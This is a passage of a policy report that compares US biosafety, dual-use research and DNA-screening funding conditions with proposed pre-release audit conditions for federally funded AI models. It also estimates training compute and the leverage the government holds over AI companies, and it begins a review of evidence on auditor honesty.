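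The NIH Guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to specially sealed rooms. At first they banned a few experiments, such as releasing a modified organism into the environment. Today a few kinds of experiment still need approval from both NIH and a local committee before they start, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026).

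If NIH pays for one recombinant DNA project at a university, the university must apply the NIH Guidelines to all its recombinant DNA work, including projects that a charity or company pays for. This rule is the best precedent for an audit condition that covers every large model a recipient trains. But it is limited to one kind of research and mostly concerns how scientists handle organisms in the laboratory. It does not stop them from publishing their findings.

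Most of the checking happens locally. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, part of the agency's grant terms, requires each organisation that does this work, including contractors under grants, to have a standing Institutional Biosafety Committee. The committee reviews the procedures, staff and facilities for each project, and at least two of its members must come from outside the institution. Since June 2025, institutions have also had to post the committee's minutes on a public website.

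The National Institutes of Health can withdraw money from a project that breaks its recombinant DNA rules and from other recombinant DNA research at the same institution. It has occasionally punished individual researchers. In 1981 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost grant money after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval.

The NIH Guidelines for recombinant DNA research were a condition of NIH funding, so they did not bind companies without it. Congress considered bills in 1977 that would have covered everyone, but passed none. NIH then invited companies to follow the Guidelines voluntarily, and many did. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines binding by local law on all recombinant DNA work in the city, including work by companies that NIH did not fund.

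No known epidemic has come from a recombinant DNA experiment, but this is weak evidence that the NIH Guidelines worked, because the original danger was probably smaller than people feared. NIH came to the same view about the danger and relaxed most of the rules within a few years.

The evidence on reporting is better, and it shows that a condition relying on recipients to report their own problems failed for years without NIH noticing. The NIH Guidelines required researchers to tell the agency promptly about serious harm to patients in gene transfer trials. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died in a University of Pennsylvania trial that used a modified cold virus to carry a gene into his liver. When NIH asked teams using the same type of virus to review their records, they reported 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which NIH had previously heard about. In 2019 NIH scaled back its separate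 oversight of gene transfer trials, reasoning that other regulators already collected much of the same information.

### Dual-use and enhanced-pathogen research

The recombinant DNA rules mainly addressed accidents. Later federal policies also address deliberate misuse, including misuse of published results, so they are more relevant to the release of AI models.

#### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*.

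That December a panel of federal advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, and the government did not try to classify the finished papers. The full methods were to go privately to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them, but nobody had a system for choosing these people or sending them the material securely. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that partial publication was not practical.

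In March the board considered revised versions of both papers. It supported Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both had appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April.

The US government paid for both projects but had very little control over publication, because the teams already had their results and had spent the money by the time the board saw the papers. An agency that wanted a say over a model's release would need to write that into the award. It would also need somewhere to send a model that was too risky to publish but useful to some researchers. The dispute suggests that such a system is very hard to set up in a few months while journals wait to publish.

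#### Policies from 2012 to 2024

The government published its first policy on "dual-use research of concern" on March 29, 2012, as the board was meeting to review the H5N1 papers again. The phrase refers to legitimate research that someone could readily misuse to do serious harm. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Agencies had to search the projects they funded for such work and agree on precautions with the researchers. If the precautions were not enough, an agency could ask the researchers to redact their papers voluntarily, or it could classify the work or stop funding it.

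A second policy, in 2014, made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying this research. It applied only to institutions that received federal money for life sciences research, but at those institutions it also covered privately funded experiments on the 15 agents.

The government also placed tighter limits on some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one. In 2014, the Obama administration paused funding for such research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). The first Trump administration replaced the pause in 2017 with a framework that required a federal panel to review certain proposals before the health department funded them. The Biden administration then combined the dual-use and gain-of-function rules in a new policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

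The new rules never took effect. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace them within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had already prepared to follow the rules.

#### The 2025 order and the policy of July 2026

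The order also required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" immediately, before OSTP had written the policy defining the term in detail. In May and June 2025, NIH issued instructions for suspending or ending such projects. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese feature on the dispute, 40 projects stopped in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended antibody studies had no direct connection with a pathogen.

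The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arrived in July 2026, almost eleven months late. It bars federal money for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The seven ways include making the agent easier to transmit, helping it resist treatment and rebuilding an extinct agent. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules were based on a list of pathogens, while this one is based on what the research might lead to.

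Research that might meet the definition goes through several stages before an agency can fund it:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project could qualify as dangerous, and an official at the institution certifies the application.
2. If it could, a local committee of at least five experts works with the scientist to weigh the risks and benefits. If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, they also write a plan for changing the experiments to avoid the danger.
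3. A single national review body examines the plan and advises the agency, within 90 days where practicable.
4. If the agency funds the project, the plan becomes part of the award terms and the local committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following it.

The policy calls the national body "independent" and "third-party", but federal agencies set it up and its members include government officials. Its review is closer to a government audit than to the private auditing in some AI proposals. Each year, the body may also examine up to 25% of the statements in which scientists said their work was not dangerous. NSF could do the same for AI by auditing a random sample of the grantees who reported that their models fell below NSF's trigger for an audit. Grantees would then have some reason to report honestly, since a model reported as below the trigger could still be audited.

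Under the policy, a university that takes federal life sciences funding must check all of its life sciences research against the definitions and report each year on any dangerous work supported by other funders. But the funding ban covers only federal money, so the university can report a privately funded experiment and continue it. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and is warned that not doing so may count against it if it later applies for it. According to a footnote, stopping all such dangerous research would require a new statute.

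The penalties are heavier than under the earlier policies. An institution can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and an agency can treat one scientist's violation as the institution's. Recipients must also agree that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. This wording is meant to make it harder for a recipient in a False Claims Act case to argue that a false statement about safety did not matter.

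The government's strictest condition on hazardous science currently exempts purely computational research, including training biological AI models and developing other biological models and software. The exemption does not cover research involving a country, institution or person on a list of foreign concerns. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make an organism that a computer designed. OSTP is to convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

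It is too early to judge the results. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees, and the 2025 suspensions stay in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are running. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told the feature's reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, expected it to discourage all research into infectious disease. They object to the wording because scientists cannot tell from it in advance whether an experiment is allowed. A funding award that withheld certificates from "dangerous" models would invite the same objection.

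### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA from companies that build it to specification, or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. Either way, someone could obtain the genes of a deadly virus without handling the virus. Screening means comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA was voluntary for years. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the practice from federal guidance in 2010, through industry standards, to revised guidance in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI then made screening a condition of federal funding, because officials thought AI might help people design dangerous organisms. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024.

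The Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening required anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Agencies then had to add this requirement to their own award terms, and the Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) gave its grant officers instructions that November. Even suppliers without government grants would have to screen their orders to keep these customers.

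The checks on suppliers were weak. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers could choose their own screening software, and the government relied mainly on their own statements that they complied. Suppliers had to screen each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the individual letters of DNA, and stricter screening was due in October 2026.

In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues cited the framework as a "less ambitious real-life approach" to the kind of condition they wanted for AI. It did not last long enough for them to learn much from it. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, and in May Executive Order 14292 directed OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask whether a new one existed.

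#### The policy of November 2026

OSTP published the replacement DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, reports that recipients of federal life sciences funding and their subrecipients will have to buy from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To be certified, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides through a service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also check its customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

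NIST will test the screening services by trying to get dangerous orders past them, a large improvement on relying on suppliers' own assurances. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, so a university's purchasing office can check compliance by looking up a name. New benchtop machines will have to block any job that a verified service has not authorised, with some exceptions for offline use. The penalties for grantees resemble those in the July pathogen policy.

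These duties are not yet fully in force. They take effect in stages until October 2027, about two and a half years after the order that displaced the old framework. There is therefore no evidence on whether the new version stops dangerous purchases or how many suppliers will join.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), relaying a report in *Science*, describes several gaps that experts have already found in the policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that it does not require suppliers to screen very short pieces of DNA, which a determined person could buy from different companies and join. A compute threshold has a similar flaw if a developer can reach the same ability through several smaller training runs. Gronvall noted that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines that laboratories already own. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary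 to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST, whose duties are "subject to the availability of funding", would have the money to do so much work so quickly.

The condition doesn't cover private buyers. Suppliers with both covered and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but NTI says that nothing requires them to, and a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The large American suppliers, which already pay for screening and have to compete with companies that don't, have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are before Congress.

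### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Only one of the four cases concerns AI research. In 2020 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which runs a large AI grant program for the university's researchers, began withholding each project's grant until the project had completed an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe the first year in *Ethics and Society Review*.

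Ethics boards at American universities protect the people who take part in a study, but generally do not consider how the results might affect everyone else. A team developing software to recognise emotions in faces, for example, would have to treat its volunteers properly, but an ethics board would not normally ask whether employers might use the software to watch their staff. The Stanford review was meant to cover harm to people outside the study.

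Applicants wrote a short statement on the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. After the institute judged the proposals' scientific merit, a panel of faculty from several disciplines read the statements. The panel could accept a statement or ask the researchers to discuss and revise it. Researchers received no money until they finished this process.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, 35 for small seed grants and six for larger awards. It asked ten of the seed-grant teams to respond to its concerns and revise their plans. The most common concerns were harm to minority groups, planning that left out the people affected, possible misuse, and data that excluded some groups. Withholding the money made researchers revise their plans, but the panel eventually supported all of the projects.

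In a survey after the review, 58% of respondents felt that it had influenced the design of their project, though the sample was small (95% confidence interval: 37% to 77%). All respondents were willing to submit future projects to the review. These answers suggest that a funding hold need not make researchers resentful, at least when the review is short and carried out by colleagues. But respondents depended on the program for money and were surveyed by the people who ran the review, so their answers may have been too favorable. The survey could not measure whether the finished research did less harm.

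The review was also much lighter than an audit. The panel read plans before researchers trained any models, and it did not test the resulting models or decide whether researchers could release them. The review covered only projects seeking money from the program, so a Stanford researcher with another funder could skip it. For the hypothetical NSF award, the nearest equivalent is the training plan that the universities submit before the expensive run. A panel could ask for changes to that plan while they would still cost little, but it could not tell NSF how dangerous the finished weights were.

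### How the conditions compare

| Condition | Work without the funder's money | Duty on purchases | Control of publication | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | Covers all recombinant DNA work at an institution with NIH money for it | None | None | In force since 1976, with many revisions |
| Pathogen policies | Funded institutions must report private work, but the 2026 ban does not cover it | None | Voluntary redaction from 2012; plans can limit information sharing from 2026 | Major changes in 2014, 2017, 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
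| DNA screening | Private buyers exempt | Grantees must use approved suppliers | None | First version displaced after about a year |
| Stanford review | Covers only projects in the grant program | None | None | Depends on the university, not on presidents |

A funding condition can cover work outside the funded project if the recipient is a university with a lot to lose. The NIH Guidelines have covered such work for decades. They are tolerable partly because a biosafety committee costs little compared with the NIH money at stake, and partly because the additional work is closely related to the work NIH funds. An AI company with one small grant has much less to lose by giving up the money.

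The DNA policy offers a way to affect companies that have no grant. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that requirements for access to the American market could also spread DNA screening to other countries without a treaty. For AI, an approved list of developers would be simpler to check than most flow-down terms, but it would work only if federally funded researchers were important customers. A company that makes most of its money from ordinary consumers and businesses would have much less reason to join the list to sell to university laboratories.

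These cases offer no good precedent for withholding a finished result until someone certifies it. The 2012 pathogen policy let agencies request redactions, but they could not require them short of classifying the research. The July 2026 policy goes further by allowing a project's risk plan to require that researchers warn a journal before submitting a paper, and to include other limits on sharing information. It does not create a system for approving papers, with a deadline and an appeal, and a strict limit on sharing would have to meet the constitutional test for publication conditions. Agencies exercise most of their control earlier, when they decide which experiments to fund. The equivalent in AI would be for NSF to refuse to fund a training run that looked too dangerous, which is legally much safer than funding it and then trying to stop the model's release.

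The conditions that began in the White House have also been less durable than the one NIH wrote. An order by the next president ended both the 2024 DNA framework and the 2024 pathogen policy the week he signed it, before the pathogen policy had taken effect. Universities had already spent money preparing for the requirements. The NIH Guidelines have no statute of their own either, so a statute can't fully explain why they survived. NIH wrote them with the scientists concerned, ran them itself, and dropped the parts that seemed unnecessary, which probably gave later administrations less to object to.

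ARI (2025), an advocacy group, wanted Congress to write the DNA purchasing duty into law so that it would survive a change of administration. The same argument applies to an AI audit, perhaps more strongly, because developers would need to hire auditors and keep records through training, and they would be slow to do either for a rule that might be gone before the model was ready. However, a change of president can also make a condition stricter. The second Trump administration discarded its predecessor's policy on pathogen research and then banned funding for some of the research that had required extra review.

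### What the cases cannot show

Nobody knows what would have happened without these conditions. Biologists had already postponed their riskiest recombinant DNA experiments before NIH wrote a rule, and companies followed the Guidelines voluntarily. Many DNA suppliers screened orders for years before any grant depended on it. Some of the caution that followed each condition would have happened anyway, but no comparison group exists to show how much. The lack of a disaster doesn't show that the rules worked, because laboratory epidemics are so rare that decades could pass without one even if the rules were useless.

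The DNA policy may eventually provide a better test. Researchers could send harmless test orders to approved and unapproved suppliers before and after October 2027, and see whether screening improved more at the approved ones. The comparison would still be imperfect because the first suppliers to join will probably be those that already screen carefully.

It is also uncertain how well lessons from biology apply to model training. A biosafety committee can inspect a laboratory's ventilation and compare a microbe with others that scientists have studied for decades. A reviewer of an AI model often has no similar model with a long safety record, and fine-tuning can change what the model does. Containment is useful in biology because the hazard is a physical organism that has to stay in the laboratory, but when the hazard is an open-weight model, the developer intends to release it.

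The H5N1 papers are a closer match to model weights, since they also couldn't be recalled once published. But misusing the papers required a laboratory and considerable skill with viruses, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights can start using the model the same day.

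## Which models federal money would reach

The biology conditions had force because universities needed federal money for the work the rules covered. In AI, companies pay for nearly all of the largest training runs, and federal agencies mostly support much smaller ones.

### AI terms in funding notices

Agencies have been free to put AI terms in their grant competitions for years, but they have rarely done so. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) searched 40,514 notices of funding opportunity from 2009 to 2024 for such terms.

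Bateyko and Levy collected funding notices from Grants.gov, the federal website that lists grant competitions, in three rounds between September 2023 and January 2025. They left out defense and intelligence agencies but kept cooperative agreements. A computer search for 13 phrases, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", found 633 notices. They reviewed these by hand and discarded irrelevant matches, such as phrases that appeared only in boilerplate. Of the remaining 407 notices, 298 directly funded AI work, such as research, software or training courses, and 109 suggested AI as a tool for some other purpose.

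Only nine notices set explicit duties or limits on AI. One from the Energy Department asked applicants to describe their AI methods and the staff responsible for them. The Library of Congress barred grantees from using generative AI to produce teaching materials, and an EPA program on water pollution refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning.

The funding condition closest to a release audit appeared in a 2018 notice from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research branch, for AI tools to combat human trafficking. Winners had to hand over their prototypes for third-party auditing at the end of the award, so the audit could not stop them from releasing a tool before then.

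The study has large gaps. Agencies generally do not have to upload the full text of a notice to Grants.gov, and NSF and NIH do not appear in the data, probably because they use their own websites. NSF is the federal agency most likely to fund a university's language model, so the count is weak evidence about the grants that matter most here. Bateyko and Levy also counted only terms that applied specifically to AI, which excludes general data management rules.

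However, White House policy suggests that the pattern is real. When OMB wrote rules in 2024 for agencies' own use of AI, advocacy groups asked it to cover grants too, but OMB exempted grants. The Trump administration's replacement does not apply to grants either, although it requires agencies to test high-impact AI they buy before deploying it.

### Monitoring and withheld grants

An audit condition would also depend on agencies noticing when a grantee broke it. *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that agencies audit grantees mostly for fraud and financial mistakes, and may lack the staff to check how grantees use AI. According to the memo, agencies take money back over procedural failures but almost never withhold it from grantees that break a program's substantive requirements.

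Sometimes an agency has no rule to enforce. Public housing officials bought security cameras with federal anti-crime grants and used them to watch tenants, in some cases with facial recognition, and to gather evidence for evictions. When members of Congress complained, the housing department found that nobody had broken a rule, as Bateyko and Levy recount. It banned automated surveillance in later grants. In other cases an agency has a rule but doesn't check whether grantees follow it. According to the memo, senators found that the Justice Department had not made sure that grantees using AI for predictive policing obeyed the civil rights laws that were a condition of their funding.

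An agency may persuade grantees to fix a problem without withholding money, so the rarity of withholding doesn't prove that grantees ignore their terms. The recent terminations over changed priorities are little evidence of better monitoring, because an agency can announce new priorities without investigating anyone. To enforce an audit condition, NSF would have to find out how much compute a model took and whether federal money contributed to it.

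### The size of publicly supported models

Some of the best-documented American models outside the big companies come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe its family of fully open language models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters. Ai2 trained that model on about 5.8 trillion tokens, counting 5.5 trillion in the main stage and 300 billion in two shorter stages. The usual formula gives:

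6 × (32 × 10^9) × (5.8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 operations

This is about one-ninth of the European threshold and one-ninetieth of the American one. Teaching the model to reason step by step increased the chip-hours by less than 10%, so including it would hardly change the result.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that experiments, failed runs and other development took 82% of the 8.34 million chip-hours behind the Olmo 3 family. If a condition counted all 8.34 million, and each hour involved as much computation as an hour of the main run, the total would be about 8 × 10^24 operations, still below the European threshold.

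A condition on NSF grants also might not have covered Olmo 3, which Ai2 trained on a commercial cluster in Texas. The clearest federal contribution was time on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where Ai2 used about 4.9 million chip-hours to produce training data. A condition on federal computing time would have covered the model.

Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes the institute's $152 million project to build open AI for science. NSF is contributing $75 million of public money under a cooperative agreement, and Nvidia is contributing the other $77 million. The project's new computing cluster came online in May 2026.

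Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 32-billion-parameter model cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. At the same cost per operation, $152 million would buy about 6 × 10^25 operations if Ai2 spent all of it on a single run. If 82% went to development again, the final run would use about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just over the European threshold. Newer chips would raise this figure because they do more work per dollar, but Ai2 also has to pay staff and support its partner universities. Ai2 does not appear able to train a model above the American threshold with this money.

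Switzerland has trained a larger model on a public supercomputer. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same as the model in the invented NSF award. *Apertus* (2025), the paper on it, estimates that training took 6.74 × 10^24 operations and that the main run took around 6 million chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the main run would cost $15 million, so the $9 million assumed for the invented award's training run looks low.

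American national laboratories have machines that could train larger models. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, has roughly 37,000 AMD chips. If all of them trained one language model at 30% of their peak speed, the training run would reach the European threshold in about four weeks and the American one in about nine months. A nine-month run is very unlikely because Oak Ridge shares the machine among many research projects.

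The leading companies use far more compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, but warns that the estimate relies on company statements that are often vague. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 took about 450 times as much compute as the largest Olmo 3 model. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the gap equals nearly four years of growth.

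| Model | Main resources | Training compute | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | Ai2, with federal computing time for data | 2.5 × 10^23 | None |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | Ai2, with federal computing time for data | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Invented NSF model | Federal grant | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Swiss public supercomputer | 6.7 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
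| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Nearly 10^27 | 10^26 |

### Public and private spending

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million for the final training runs of released models, and projected about $9 billion for 2025. At the 2025 rate, NSF's $75 million for the Ai2 project would cover about three days of OpenAI's spending.

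Capital spending is larger still. According to Epoch AI's 2026 figures, a single data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion. Federal agencies committed $239.5 billion to project grants in 2024, across every subject they fund. In the AI-related notices that Bateyko and Levy studied, the average maximum award at nearly every agency was between $250,000 and $8 million. A grantee that spent all $8 million on computing, at Olmo 3's cost per operation, could buy about 3 × 10^24 operations.

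The federal program closest to frontier AI is AI Forge, which NSF developed with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It pays universities to study how models work internally, how to keep them under control and how to protect them from attack. In a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA planned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. GovSignals, which operates the program's website, lists a first-round cap of $1.5 million per project in *About AI Forge*, with computing budgeted separately.

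These projects are unlikely to produce very large models. DARPA (2026) wants the program to complement commercial work instead of duplicating it, and many of the teams will probably study models that companies have already built. DARPA also expects the teams to share their results under permissive open-source licences. A release hold would delay this sharing and mostly affect small experimental models.

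According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, frontier companies will join universities and government agencies in a forum that chooses, funds and manages AI Forge's research. DARPA could make release audits a condition of joining, but a company would lose little by staying out. It would give up some influence and contact with university researchers, but could still use results the teams published under open licences.

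The NSF-led National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing through a public-private pilot. An agency that supplies the computers can read the size of a training run from its own logs, so it could easily enforce a compute threshold. In a 2025 submission to the White House, the think tank IFP proposed that NAIRR also host American open-source models free or at a discount. NSF could require an audit before hosting a model, but the developer could still publish the weights on another website.

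### What a company would lose by refusing

Research grants give the government almost no leverage over the leading companies, but it can offer them other things. A company would weigh the loss of each against the cost of an audit and the wait for a certificate.

Suppose a company has $20 billion in annual revenue, a new flagship model raises that by 10%, and half of the extra revenue is profit. An eight-week wait would cost the company about $154 million in profit. An assumed audit fee of $5 million brings the total to about $160 million for each flagship model. If the auditor worked alongside the company's own testers and delayed release by only one week, the total would be about $24 million. Most of the cost comes from the delay, so an agency could make the condition much easier to accept by having the audit start before training ends.

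#### Defense contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a company billed the full amount over two years and kept half of it as profit, losing the contract would cost it $50 million a year. The company would probably refuse an audit that delayed its flagship model by eight weeks, but might accept one that took one week.

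The contract could also lead to more defense work, so refusing would cost a company more. But the Pentagon wants the best models for its own staff, so cutting off a supplier would hurt it too. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use shows that a company may risk defense business over a term it dislikes, although Anthropic would presumably object less to a safety audit.

#### Federal land, permits and loans

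IFP proposed a larger bargain in the same submission. The government would set up "Special Compute Zones" where companies could quickly build clusters of at least five gigawatts, several times the power of the New Carlisle site. It would speed up permits and help builders get scarce equipment, such as transformers, and financing for new power plants. In return, companies would have to protect their models from theft by foreign governments. IFP argued that companies underinvest in this protection because each fears falling behind its rivals, and that faster construction would make the investment worthwhile.

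If a $35 billion data center earned a 10% annual return, a six-month delay would cost about $1.75 billion. That is far more than the assumed cost of an audit, even including an eight-week wait. But companies can build on private land or rent computing power elsewhere. The government also has less to withhold once the site is running, so it would need to write continuing duties into a lease, with penalties for breaking them.

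The company that gets the land may also not be the one that trains the model. At New Carlisle, for example, a condition on Amazon would affect Anthropic's models only if Amazon had to impose the same terms on its customers. A security requirement fits this arrangement more easily than a pre-release audit requirement, because the owner of the building controls much of the security but normally has no say over when a customer releases a model.

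A federal loan would give the government leverage for longer, since the borrower has to meet the loan's terms until it repays the money. If the government lent $10 billion at 1.5 percentage points below the market rate, the borrower would save $150 million a year, close to the assumed cost of one audit with an eight-week wait. Smaller developers would value the loan more than Amazon or Google would, since those two can already borrow at low rates.

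#### Purchases by grant recipients

If grant recipients could buy AI services only from compliant companies, the pressure on AI companies to comply would depend on how much recipients spend. If recipients spent 1% of the $239.5 billion on AI services, they would spend about $2.4 billion a year. A company with a quarter of those sales and a 50% profit margin would lose about $300 million a year in profit by refusing audits. If recipients spent only 0.1%, the company would lose about $30 million, and many companies would give up those customers rather than accept an eight-week wait.

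This duty could also hurt the researchers it covers. AI Forge teams, for instance, may need credits to use commercial models. If the leading developer refused audits, a team funded to find weaknesses in its model could lose access to that model. An exemption for safety research would avoid this problem while only slightly reducing the pressure on the company.

The figures below use the assumptions above, with one flagship release a year.

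| What the company would lose | Assumed loss | Accepts an 8-week wait costing $160 million? | Accepts a 1-week wait costing $24 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge-sized award | $1.5 million once | No | No |
| Defense contract | $50 million a year | No | Probably |
| Cheap federal loan | $150 million a year | Uncertain | Yes |
| Sales to grant recipients | $30 million to $300 million a year | Uncertain | Probably |
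| Six months' progress on a data center | $1.75 billion once | Yes, for several years of releases | Yes |

A company would lose more from a delay if it were richer, and less if its rivals also had to wait. It would also be more inclined to refuse the condition if it expected to overturn it in court, and a court is more likely to overturn a condition that reaches far beyond the funded work.

### The threshold dilemma

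A threshold of 10^26 operations would select the right models for a frontier safety rule but cover almost no grantees, because developing such models takes far more money than a typical research grant provides. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030.

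Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring in many more company models and perhaps one future model from Ai2. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level, and GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A federal grant condition would apply to almost none of them.

A threshold of 10^24 training operations would be low enough to cover academic and nonprofit models such as the larger Olmo 3, but stronger models are already publicly available. On GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, Ettinger and colleagues report 57.5% for the best Olmo model and 67.3% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model released earlier. Olmo did better on some mathematics tests. Still, a person looking for dangerous scientific help would have had little reason to wait for Olmo, so delaying its release would have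 prevented little harm.

A $1 million audit would have added more than a third to the $2.75 million Ai2 spent on training the model. The eight-week process in the hypothetical award would have roughly doubled the time to release, since training and evaluation took about 56 days. Ai2 also publishes intermediate checkpoints from its training runs so that other scientists can study how a model learns. If every file needed its own certificate, the auditor might have to examine many versions of the same model, most weaker than the final one.

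Ai2 would probably accept these burdens because it could otherwise lose $75 million in NSF money. The condition would therefore put the most pressure on a developer whose models add little to the danger, and very little on xAI or OpenAI.

Some smaller models may still be worth auditing, since compute is an imperfect guide to danger. Auditors could also practise on fully open models, because the training text is available and they can trace a model's answers back to it. A few paid pilot audits would provide that practice without delaying every academic release.

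For the rest, NSF could compare each funded model with the best open-weight model available. It would require a full audit only if the new model did clearly better on tests of dangerous abilities, including after fine-tuning. The larger Olmo 3 might then need only a short test, while a small model that gave unusually good advice on making a virus would need a full audit. NSF would have to update the comparison as stronger models came out, but it would not have to guess how many operations make a model dangerous.

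## Experiments on whether auditors report honestly and find faults

An audit makes a release safer only if the auditor can find a dangerous fault and is willing to report it. Researchers have tested auditors' honesty mainly outside AI, in settings where the researchers could compare the reports with the truth. They have tested auditors' ability by planting faults in language models and asking people or software to find them.

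### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether auditors report honestly comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the Gujarat High Court has required many of the most polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, as the universities would under the simplest version of the invented NSF award. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

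The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could disqualify them for false reports. But a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the area, cost about $850, and factories paid only about $510 for an audit on average, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, picked at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

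- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $960, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned about $1,120 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $745.

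The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of these factories, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

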